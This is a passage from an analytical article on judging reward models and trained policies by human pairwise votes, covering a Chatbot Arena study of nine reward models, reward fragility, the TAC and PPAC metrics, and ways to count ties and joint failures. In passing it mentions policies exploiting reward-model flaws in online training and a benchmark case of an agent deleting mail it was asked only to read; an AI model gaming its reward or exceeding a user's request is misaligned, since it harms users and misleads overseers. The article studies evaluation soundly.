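where p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability under the untouched base, τ is 0.1, and σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start p equals p₀, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. It shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

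A reward model influences this training only through its ranking of the 16 answers. The resulting pair is the same whether the model scores one answer far above another or only just above it.

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Both models answer the same prompt, so every comparison is a matched pair. The site showed the names after the vote, but they were only labels such as "dpo-test-3". The nine trained models and three untouched Llama models met only each other, over six days in September 2024. (The text of the paper mentions 13 models, but its results list 12, and the average number of votes per model also fits 12.)

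The researchers collected 12,190 votes from an estimated 6,120 people, at least half of whom voted only once. Blinding mattered because several of the researchers had helped build Athene, the family to which two of the nine reward models belong.

### The scores

The table gives each model's Arena score, a Bradley-Terry strength on the 400-point scale. The last column, from a separate test, shows how often each reward model preferred the same answer as the voter in 16,038 earlier Arena comparisons, leaving out ties.

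| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval | Score after style control | Agreement with earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B) | 1228 | 1218 to 1238 | 1229 | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 | 1209 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 | 1203 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 | 1201 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 | 1197 | 59.1% |
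| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 | 1185 | 60.6% |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B, the base) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 | 1177 | |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 | 1171 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 1170 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 1170 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 | 1170 | 59.3% |
| None (Llama-3-8B) | 1152 | 1143 to 1162 | 1152 | |

The best trained model leads the worst by 44 points, so it would win about 56% of their comparisons. It leads the runner-up by 7 points, for an expected win rate of 51%. Four of the nine trained models scored below the base, so training on a well-regarded reward model can bring no visible benefit. These models' intervals overlap almost completely with the base's, however, so the data don't show that their rewards did harm. Four others scored clearly above the base, and ArmoRM is a borderline case.

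The 56% win rate after training is close to the 57% rate at which the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama would beat the 8-billion-parameter base. Many Arena prompts are probably easy enough for both models, in which case even a large difference in ability produces a modest win rate. By that standard, the choice of reward model mattered a lot.

Voters compared each pair of models about 190 times, so each pair's win rate has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. Even the best model's lead over the worst would be uncertain from their direct comparisons alone. The Bradley-Terry model reduces this uncertainty by combining all the votes on each model, about 2,000 on average, including those from comparisons with shared opponents.

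### Whether only the reward varied

Frick and colleagues write that the variation in the final rankings, apart from noise, is "dependent only on the reward model choice". This is true if noise includes chance differences between training runs. But each reward model was used to train only one copy, so the intervals in the table don't account for those differences, and neither did the intervals for the off-road robot.

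The two InternLM2 reward models show why this matters. The model trained with the smaller one scored 31 points higher than the model trained with the larger one, and their intervals are far apart. If repeated training with the same reward model gave scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, two such runs would differ by at least 31 points about one time in seven, and the surprising result could easily be luck. With a standard deviation of 3 points, luck in training would not explain it. All nine copies started from the same model and trained on pairs drawn from the same answers, so luck probably plays a smaller part than it does for a robot trained from scratch. Nobody measured how much luck mattered, though repeating some of the runs would have done so.

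The match between the reward model and the model it trains may also matter. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that performance could fall significantly when the two came from different model lineages. Three of the four lowest-scoring models in the table learned from reward models outside the Llama family, so their low scores may partly reflect a poor match with the Llama base model. This is only a possibility, because InternLM2-7B is also outside the Llama family and did well, and Malik and colleagues used a different training method.

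Frick and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested only nine reward models because of the cost, and they say the results hold for this base model and training method. They also note that an online method might require different qualities in a reward model.

### Flaws that offline training can hide

DPO was used offline here. The base model wrote all the answers before training began, so no reward model scored answers from a model already trained on its scores. Online methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keep generating and scoring new answers during training, so the model can learn to exploit whatever the reward model scores too highly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may be misleading if it is measured on other outputs, because online training uses the reward model only on the current policy's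 outputs.

Another test by Frick and colleagues suggests that such flaws exist. They had each reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to questions with verifiable solutions. With a sound reward model, more candidates should lead to more correct picks. When InternLM2-7B chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its average score across five benchmarks peaked at 0.565 but fell to 0.462 with all 32 candidates. Each added candidate was another chance for it to rate a wrong answer highest. The fall was much smaller on answers by Llama-3-8B, from 0.608 to 0.581. The model trained on this reward came third of the nine in the public vote, but its training used only Llama's own answers, 16 per prompt.

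### Good behaviour from a reward that can't teach it again

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, show how far a policy's quality can diverge from that of its reward. Like Christiano and colleagues, they trained an agent, the "sampler", while fitting the reward to comparisons of its behaviour. They then froze the reward and used it to train new agents, the "relearners", from scratch. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the researchers could measure both kinds of agent exactly.

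One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They ran the reward learning ten times per setting and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners.

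This is probably because a sampler that trains for longer soon runs well, so most of the comparisons are between two good runs. The reward model then learns little about the difference between flailing and running, so it gives a new agent the least guidance at the start of training, when the agent is still flailing.

If people had voted on the samplers' videos, they would presumably have preferred the samplers that trained for longer. Anyone who then chose the preferred agent's reward would have chosen the one that was worse for training agents.

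A smaller experiment shows the same thing with two rewards whose policies were equally good. An agent in a two-room world earned points for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely went outside, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward there. A single neural network sometimes assigned high rewards to places the sampler hadn't visited. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks weakened the false rewards, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so a vote on them would not have distinguished the fragile reward from the robust one.

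These environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues did not find the effect of longer training in their two-room world. They also accept that a fragile reward may not matter to someone who only needs the policy and can discard the reward. It matters if the reward will be reused, for example to train a larger model.

The nine-reward experiment is a stronger test than a vote on samplers because every reward model was finished before training began, as in the off-road robot study. But all nine trained models started as copies of one competent model, so a high score is weak evidence of how the same reward would guide a weaker or very different model.

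A good reward can produce a poor policy if training is unstable or its settings are badly chosen, as Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*. The nine copies shared one learning rate and one value of τ, which may have suited some rewards better than others.

### Longer answers and tidier formatting

Voters may favour long answers with headings and bullet points whatever the content. Frick and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with style control, which adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

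P(A beats B) = σ(a - b + w × difference in style)

The style measures are an answer's length and its Markdown formatting. The model estimates the weights w and the strengths a and b together from the votes. If longer answers win more often regardless of which model wrote them, w accounts for that advantage, so the strengths do not include it.

Adjusting for style hardly changed the ranking. The best model's lead over the base fell from 38 points to 32, so about a sixth of it was associated with style. The adjustment can overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they explain more, and voters may prefer them for that reason. It can also miss features such as a flattering tone.

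Style control also weakened the link between the reward models' agreement with earlier votes and the scores of the models they trained, though the researchers describe the decrease as slight. A decrease would be expected if reward models and voters favored the same styles, since a reward model that scores long answers higher agrees more with voters who prefer them and also trains a model that those voters prefer. The correlations with tests of factual correctness stayed the same.

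The agreement test included a dummy reward model called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently prefers the longer answer. It matched the voters' choice 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine real reward models did. When voters chose the shorter answer, it matched their choice only 6% of the time. OffsetBias was one of those three real models, yet it produced a model clearly better than the base and was second-best of the nine at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

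### Benchmark scores and the vote

Training nine models and collecting 12,190 votes is too expensive for routine use. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, and in 2024 the standard benchmark was RewardBench. Frick and colleagues report that, among these nine, the reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that were less popular in Arena.

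This doesn't mean that a low RewardBench score is a good sign. The researchers picked the nine models from the top of RewardBench, and a measure that separates good reward models from terrible ones may still fail to rank the good ones. With nine data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.67 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same caution applies to the researchers' proposed replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes the agreement test in the table. They report a correlation of 0.77 with the vote. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures before highlighting the best ones.

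Across the nine reward models in the table, overall agreement with earlier votes correlates with the Arena scores at 0.71. Without the two Athene models, the correlation drops to 0.28. Most of the apparent predictive power therefore comes from these two related models, which did well on both measures.

### Checking a reward without training a policy

For robots and game agents, researchers have proposed similar substitutes for the train-and-watch test. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the candidate reward ranks the same pairs by their total discounted reward, and the coefficient measures the agreement:

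TAC = (P - Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. If the two rankings match on 80 of 100 pairs and conflict on 20, TAC is 0.6. A TAC of 1 means full agreement, and -1 means that the reward ranks every pair the opposite way. Rescaling the reward or adding potential shaping does not change TAC, as long as the trajectories have the same starting conditions.

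Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus one, so Athene-RM-70B's agreement of 66.6% would give a TAC of 0.33. TAC therefore has the same weaknesses as any accuracy score, including its dependence on which pairs people judged.

TAC can also compare whole policies by averaging each one's reward over many attempts. In an example from the 2025 paper, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car. A person who finds that crash rate unacceptable would rank the parked car higher, which would lower the reward's TAC score before any car was trained on it.

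TAC seems to help people who write rewards by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each example trajectory, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The p-value was 0.042, but the test was one-sided and the groups were very small. One of the researchers labelled all the comparisons, so "alignment" here means agreement with one person.

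TAC's main attraction is that it can reduce the number of agents that need to be trained. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that one full training run for a racing agent takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. They had a language model write many candidate rewards and trained agents only on those with the highest TAC. However, their comparisons came from another AI model that watched the races, so TAC measured agreement with that model rather than with people.

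### A ladder of policies

Wang and colleagues object that simple pairs are too coarse to tell a good reward from a mediocre one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), turns the pairs into a ladder of policies:

1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom rung.
2. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate how good each action would be if an expert took over afterwards.
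3. Shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates, and repeat. In theory every step improves the policy, so the order of the rungs is known.
4. Run each policy from the starting state of each comparison, and rank the policies by the total that the candidate reward gives them.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between this order and the ladder's order.

PPAC is the average of these correlations over all N comparisons:

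PPAC = (1/N) × Σ ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is Spearman's rank correlation for comparison i. With five rungs, a reward that swaps two neighbours gets 0.9, and one that reverses the whole ladder gets -1.

Building the ladder involves training policies, but only once for all the candidate rewards. Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a grid game, in which the agent fetches a key to open a door, and on HalfCheetah. They created rewards of known quality by adding to the true reward a bonus for an unrelated goal.

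| Candidate reward | TAC, grid game | PPAC, grid game | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | -1.00 | -0.94 | -1.00 | -0.93 |

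TAC gave a perfect score to a reward that would divert an agent from its task to an unrelated goal. But every comparison was between a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, which is an easy test, and easy cases had also made Robometer look accurate. Including an agent that pursued the unrelated goal in some of the pairs would probably have revealed the fault.

PPAC makes finer distinctions by assuming that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert. This is a strong assumption, because in real human comparisons the preferred attempt may only be the less bad of two. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs good estimates of the expert's values, and that a high score supports a reward only in situations the trajectories cover. No people took part in their experiments, so the results show that PPAC can detect faults planted in a reward, but not that it can predict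 which trained agent people would choose.

### Later tests of prediction

Language model researchers have since tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict the quality of the models trained with them, with mixed results. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from mostly new prompts, with one correct answer among four for most questions. Its scores correlated strongly with performance when a reward model was used only to pick the best of several answers. They call the benchmark a helpful signal for PPO training, but warn that choosing the top-scoring reward model doesn't ensure a good trained model.

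How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained model's performance can depend on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes online training of one starting model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' ratings, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. On one dataset, their accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, and its correlation with the trained models' performance was 0.37. A score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95.

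These papers tend to find that the measure they introduce predicts best, so each result needs independent confirmation. They also don't settle whether the measures predict human choices, because a trained model's benchmark results or ratings can differ from the results of a blind vote. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises earlier studies for checking trained models with indirect tests or with language-model judges that had no criteria suited to the task. If a reward model and a language-model judge both give long answers higher scores, their scores can correlate strongly even when people would prefer a different model.

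## Skipped comparisons and trials where both agents fail

Researchers have to decide how to count comparisons without a winner when they calculate a preference rate. Such comparisons are common. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied almost 1.8 million blind votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters called a tie in 18.7% of them and said that both answers were bad in another 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes had no winner.

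The share of trials where both agents fail can be much higher for robots. In the RoboColosseum trials, no competitor completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. If two policies each succeed 13% of the time, independently of each other, both fail in 76% of their paired trials.

### Why a rater makes no choice

A single skip button lumps together at least five situations:

- Both attempts were good, and the rater has no preference. This is evidence that the two policies are about equal in that scene.
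- Both attempts failed, and the rater sees no point in ranking them. The task may have been too hard for either policy, and the result says little about how they compare on tasks they can do.
- The rater can't tell which attempt is better. Perhaps one robot took a shorter path and the other stayed further from a ditch, and the instructions don't explain which matters more. Clearer instructions might bring out a preference.
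- The clip is unreadable, because the video froze or the robot left the frame. This is a recording fault, but it can still depend on the policy, since a fast robot may leave the frame more often than a slow one.
- The rater isn't paying attention, and skipping is the quickest way to the next paid comparison.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a public arena that distinguishes most of these cases. Two agents carry out a user's computer task at the same time on identical virtual desktops. After watching both recordings, a judge can pick a winner, call a tie, declare both results unacceptable or abstain. If the judge abstains, the software logs the reason, requeues the pair for another judge and leaves the abstention out of the ratings. It also excludes pairs in which an outage stopped one agent from producing anything, and votes that came in faster than anyone could have read the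 results. The site publishes a count for each kind of exclusion.

Kovuru and Jannu make the product, and all the figures in their paper are illustrative. Their design is useful for keeping records, but there is no evidence yet of how often judges would give each answer.

### Dropping pairs in training and in evaluation

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues treated "equal" and "can't compare" as different answers. They gave equal pairs a split label, half for each clip, and left incomparable pairs out of the database.

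The split label pulls the two predicted rewards together. Take the earlier example of clips with predicted rewards of 2.0 and 1.2, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 0.69 probability that the rater picks A. If the rater calls the clips equal, the penalty is

-½ ln(0.69) - ½ ln(0.31) = 0.77

The penalty for a pair labeled equally good is lowest when the reward function gives both clips the same total, and even then it is ln 2, or about 0.69. An incomparable pair adds no penalty, so the function can score either clip higher.

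Christiano and colleagues also ran versions in which a program replaced the rater and chose the clip with the higher true score. In some Atari games, many short clips contain no points, and the program marked two such clips as equal. The researchers considered these ties informative as long as they weren't too common. If every pair were a tie, a constant reward would fit the data perfectly, and an agent can't learn from a constant reward.

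Dropping incomparable pairs is tolerable in training because the software keeps sending new pairs and the reward function can learn from those that raters do judge, though it learns less about situations that confuse people. In evaluation, the result is a share of the comparisons, so dropping pairs changes what that share describes. Dropping pairs can also favour one policy. If robot A tends to fail by driving into bushes, where the camera loses sight of it, and raters mark those pairs as incomparable, dropping them removes many of A's losses.

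### One set of answers, several preference rates

Let W be the number of comparisons that a policy wins, L the number it loses and S the number of skips, with N = W + L + S. Researchers can then report any of the following:

- W / (W + L), the share of decided comparisons.
- W / N, the share of all comparisons. A skip counts against both policies, so their rates add up to less than 100%.
- (W + S/2) / N, which gives each policy half a win for a skip.
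- The range from W / N to (W + S) / N, which covers every result that was possible if raters had decided all the skipped pairs.

The three sets of counts below are hypothetical. All of them give a W / N of 23%.

| Wins | Losses | Skips | W / N | W / (W + L) | (W + S/2) / N | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 77 | 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 23 | 17 | 60 | 23% | 57.5% | 53% | 23% to 83% |
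| 23 | 7 | 70 | 23% | 76.7% | 58% | 23% to 93% |

A policy "preferred in 23% of comparisons" may have been badly beaten or come out ahead, depending on how many comparisons were skipped. Out of 100 comparisons, it could have 23 wins and 77 losses, or 23 wins, 17 losses and 60 skips.

This is why the preference-only robot's 23.1% in the off-road study can't be interpreted without the number of skipped comparisons. Even if the rate excludes them, it could be based on nearly all of the pairs or a small fraction of them.

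The half-credit rate is always closer to 50% than the rate among decided comparisons, or equal to it:

half-credit rate - 50% = share decided × (decided rate - 50%)

With 60 skips in 100, this is 0.40 × 7.5 = 3 points. The two rates therefore always put the same policy ahead and differ only in the size of the lead.

W / (W + L) measures how often people prefer the new policy when they see a difference. The half-credit rate is a fair summary if most skips are real ties. W / N is useful for deciding whether a costly replacement is worthwhile. The new policy would be visibly better in 23% of scenes, visibly worse in 17%, and neither in 60%. W / N can mislead readers if it is printed without the other two percentages.

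The full range is the cautious choice when raters couldn't tell which agent was better or the clips were unreadable, because they might have had a preference under better conditions. It is too pessimistic for real ties, where raters had no preference. A policy stays ahead under every possible outcome of the skipped comparisons only if its wins outnumber its losses and skips combined (W > L + S).

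### Forcing a choice

Researchers can also remove the skip option. For their moon-lander study, Muslimani and colleagues had an expert choose the preferred clip in each of 148 pairs, and the label could only be 1 or -1. If both landers crashed, the expert still had to choose one of the clips.

Forcing raters to choose can reveal weak preferences. Suppose raters skipped 60 of 100 pairs but would have chosen the policy in 40 of those 60 if forced. The policy would then win 63% of the pairs, whereas counting each skip as half a win gives it 53%. If the raters really had no preference, they would be guessing. The expected rate would still be 53% as long as the software randomises the sides, but the guesses would add a standard deviation of √60 / 2, or about 3.9 points. Readers also couldn't distinguish 100 firm judgements from 40 firm ones and 60 guesses.

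Offering a "no preference" answer doesn't remove all the guesses. In taste tests, people who get two identical samples often name a favourite, even when they can say they have none. Evaluators can check for this by including some pairs of nearly identical attempts by the same policy.

For training, Muslimani and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage from bad labels. Their penalty for a pair is

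1 - y × tanh(α × difference in total reward)

where y is the label and α sets how sharply the penalty responds to the difference. The penalty never exceeds 2, so a label that contradicts the reward badly can't dominate the fit. They prove that, as α grows without limit, mislabelled pairs don't change which reward is best, provided that some reward fits all the correct labels and each pair has less than a 50% chance of a wrong one. A forced choice between two equally good clips is a coin toss with no correct answer, so the proof doesn't cover it. In the moon-lander test, agents trained this way landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, against 50% with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, a difference well within chance (p = 0.29).

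### Comparing only successful attempts

Another way to avoid joint failures is to show raters only pairs in which both agents succeeded. This can reverse the result.

Suppose agent A succeeds in 90 of 100 scenes and agent B in 50, independently. When only one succeeds, raters choose that one. When both succeed, they prefer B in 30 of the 45 scenes, perhaps because it moves more smoothly. When neither succeeds, they skip the comparison.

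| Outcome | Scenes | A preferred | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither succeeds | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Among joint successes, people prefer A in 15 of 45 scenes (33%), compared with 60 of 95 (63%) among all decided scenes. The 33% measures how often people prefer A's way of doing the task when both robots finish it. B fails half the time, so the 33% doesn't show that B's reward was better.

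B's smoothness may be connected to its failures. A robot that never slows down near obstacles looks impressive when it gets through, and the filter keeps those drives while removing most of the ones that end in a collision. The problem is worse in real scenes because both policies tend to fail in the hard ones. The joint successes therefore come mainly from easy scenes, and raters learn little about how either policy behaves in hard ones.

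Even so, restricting the question to successes is sometimes right. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, built a benchmark for AI judges from 1,019 recordings of computer-using agents, of which human annotators classed 440 as successes and 579 as failures. The annotators scored only the successes for how well the actions matched the user's intent:

- 1 if every action served the task.
- 0.5 for one or two minor stray actions without lasting effects, such as putting an item in a shopping cart temporarily.
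- 0 for a clear violation with a lasting effect, such as deleting mail that the user had only asked the agent to read.

Of the 440 successes, 380 scored 1, 59 scored 0.5 and one scored 0. The failed runs instead got tags for the causes of failure, most often errors in reasoning or planning. Sun and colleagues rated single runs, not pairs, but the filter works the same way.

Skipping the comparison when both agents fail makes sense here because the question "did the agent do anything the user wouldn't have wanted?" is hard to interpret for an agent that gave up. An agent that opened the wrong program and stopped has done nothing objectionable, so it could score 1 for the same reason that the random Minecraft player did little harm to the village.

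The filter also leaves out the worst cases. An agent that deletes the mail and then fails the task gets an error tag but no intent score. Sun and colleagues also removed the single run that scored 0, treating it as a safety concern, so no score below 0.5 remains. Of the remaining successes, 87% have a perfect score. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often such agents harm their users, and Sun and colleagues don't present it that way.

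An earlier filter removed runs spoiled by the environment, such as a website blocking the agent, so that a failure would reflect the agent's own performance. But the faults listed for removal include crashes caused by an agent's actions, and some of those should arguably count as failures.

Comparing only successful trials is most defensible when someone checks each result before using it and can discard failures. For example, a programmer who accepts code only after it passes the tests mostly cares about differences between working versions. Excluding failures is also reasonable when the two policies succeed about equally often on the same scenes. In either case, readers need the success rates and the number of excluded pairs alongside the preference rate.

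### Two models of ties

A statistical model that ranks several policies needs a rule for ties. Kovuru and Jannu count a tie as half a win for each side and mention two older alternatives that use the data to estimate the tendency to call ties.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that a rater names a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold h. With a and b as the strengths of the two policies,

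P(A wins) = σ(a - b - h)

P(B wins) = σ(b - a - h)

P(tie) = 1 - P(A wins) - P(B wins)

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Davidson's model of 1970 treats a tie as a third option whose weight depends on both strengths:

P(A wins) = exp(a) / D

P(B wins) = exp(b) / D

P(tie) = ν × exp((a + b) / 2) / D

where D = exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b) / 2), and ν describes how readily raters call ties. If h or ν is 0, ties never happen and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

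The choice affects the size of the lead. Treating the 60 skips in the example as ties, with 23 wins and 17 losses, gives:

| Method | Estimated lead, a - b | Elo points | Tie setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.30 | 53 | ν = 3.03 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties left out | 0.30 | 53 | |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.19 | 33 | h = 1.40 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties as half wins | 0.12 | 21 | |

Under Davidson's model, the odds among decided comparisons depend only on the two policies' strengths, so leaving out ties doesn't distort the lead. Under Rao and Kupper's model, comparisons that look closer than a threshold become ties, so leaving them out exaggerates the lead. Researchers can't tell which model is right from a single pair of policies, because both fit the three counts perfectly. With several policies, they can check which model better predicts the number of ties between unequal opponents.

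Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge that half wins are an approximation. Their made-up example has 29 ties in 211 votes, which is enough to estimate a tie setting. They say that estimating one would change the margins of error, but they haven't worked out by how much.

### Whether ties mean that policies are equal

All these methods except leaving ties out treat a tie as some evidence that two policies are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

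Skipping rating updates after draws improved prediction accuracy, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for the three other rating systems. For Elo on the search dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

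Tang and colleagues suspect that draws depend more on the question than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Two models will often give equally correct answers to an easy factual question, even if one is more capable overall.

They also found that the gap between two models' ratings barely affected the chance of a draw, and they treat this as evidence against the usual interpretation. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Davidson's model also predicts a small effect. If equal models draw 35% of the time, it predicts that models 200 Elo points apart draw 31.5% of the time, or 0.90 times as often. Tang and colleagues found ratios between 0.89 and 0.96 for the widest gaps. The link between draws and easy questions is a more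 serious problem for the tie models, which have no term for the task. RoboArena's ranking model is better suited to handle it because it estimates task difficulty.

The study can't show how to count joint failures, because it puts them in the same category as all other draws. Draws where both answers are useless may need a different counting rule from draws where both are excellent.

### Ways to count a joint failure

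Kovuru and Jannu store "both unacceptable" under its own label but score it as a tie, reasoning that the answer describes quality and expresses no preference between the agents. Every judged pair then contributes to the ranking, and the separate label can still be used for other purposes.

The drawback is that a task neither agent can do moves the ratings closer together. In their worked example, agent A has a rating of 1,140 and agent B 1,050, so A should win about 63% of the time. By their formulas, a "both unacceptable" vote would take about 2.7 points from A's running rating and add about 2.7 to B's, even if the task was impossible.

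In a large ranking, it hardly matters how ties and "both are bad" votes are counted. Chen and colleagues rated 129 models twice, once counting these votes as half wins and once using only decisive votes, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999. But the correlation can be high even if all the gaps between models grow or shrink in proportion. This matters more in a study of two or four policies, which often reports the preference rate itself as its main result. The counting rule can then determine whether a lead looks narrow or large.

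Leaving out trials where both policies fail is reasonable if the question is only which policy is better at tasks that at least one of them can do. But it makes a policy look better than it is if readers don't also learn how often both failed. For example, a policy that wins 75% of 24 decided pairs has won only 18 of 100 trials if both policies failed in the other 76.

Ranking failed trials uses more of the information in them. A robot arm that stops just short of a cup has failed less badly than one that knocks it off the table, and a developer wants to know which policy is nearer to success. Ranking matters even more in training, because a new policy fails almost every time. If evaluators treated all failures as equal, a reward fitted to their choices couldn't guide the policy towards its first success.

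For a person who wanted the drawer closed, though, two open drawers may be equally useless. Ranked failures can also swamp the result. Suppose that two policies each complete 13% of their tasks, independently, and raters prefer A's failures to B's in 60% of joint failures but split evenly otherwise. A's preference rate is then

0.757 × 60% + 0.243 × 50% = 58%

although A completes no more tasks than B. A reader who takes 58% as evidence of a more capable robot would be wrong.

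### Rising standards

The number of joint failures also depends on what raters are willing to accept. Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple rule. If q_A and q_B are the qualities that a voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

The share of rejections can therefore rise because the answers get worse, r goes up, or the voter looks more closely and notices more faults.

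To rule out changes in the models as the cause, they selected 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

As voters rejected both answers more often, they picked a winner less often, while the share of ties hardly changed. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters kept preferring the same models but were less often satisfied with either answer.

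Harder questions could have had the same effect. But after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the questions' language, type and difficulty, the rise was almost as large, at 1.63 points a month. Among easy English questions, it was 1.30 points. The rise also appeared over time among votes from the same network address, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. This is good evidence that stricter judging explains at least part of the rise. The log doesn't contain the questions, so other changes in what people asked could have contributed. It also doesn't show whether voters raised their standards or just looked more closely.

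If raters became stricter and rejected both agents more often, W / N would fall even if the policies stayed the same. Suppose that A wins 50 comparisons and B wins 25, with 10 ties and 15 joint rejections. A year later, stricter raters give the same two policies 44 and 22 wins, with 10 ties and 24 joint rejections. A's wins have fallen from 50% to 44% of all comparisons but are still 67% of the decided ones.

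A team that tests one reward in spring and another in autumn therefore shouldn't compare their rejection rates directly. The simplest remedy is to have the same raters judge both sets of recordings in the same period, in random order. If that isn't possible, the team can keep some old recordings in the evaluation and measure how verdicts on them change. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by estimating the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

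### Reporting all the outcomes

Chen and colleagues recommend asking raters for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison. This records which attempt was better even when both failed, without presenting either as a success. "No difference" and "can't tell" answers are worth adding, so that raters don't have to guess.

As with questions about rules, the preference should come first. If there is an independent check of success, researchers can use that instead of the judgement of acceptability. They can then publish the counts in a single table. Here is one way in which the 23 wins, 17 losses and 60 skips could break down:

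| Outcome | A preferred | B preferred | No difference | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 12 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Only A succeeds | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B succeeds | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither succeeds | 2 | 2 | 30 | 6 |

Unreadable clips and votes from inattentive raters should be counted separately beneath the table, with the reason for each exclusion and the policy whose recording was faulty.

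Readers can use such a table to calculate every rate in this section and to see that A succeeded in 55 scenes, B succeeded in 50, and 36 of the 60 skips were joint failures. Researchers still need to choose their headline rate before they open the key, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick whichever of 23% and 57.5% they preferred.

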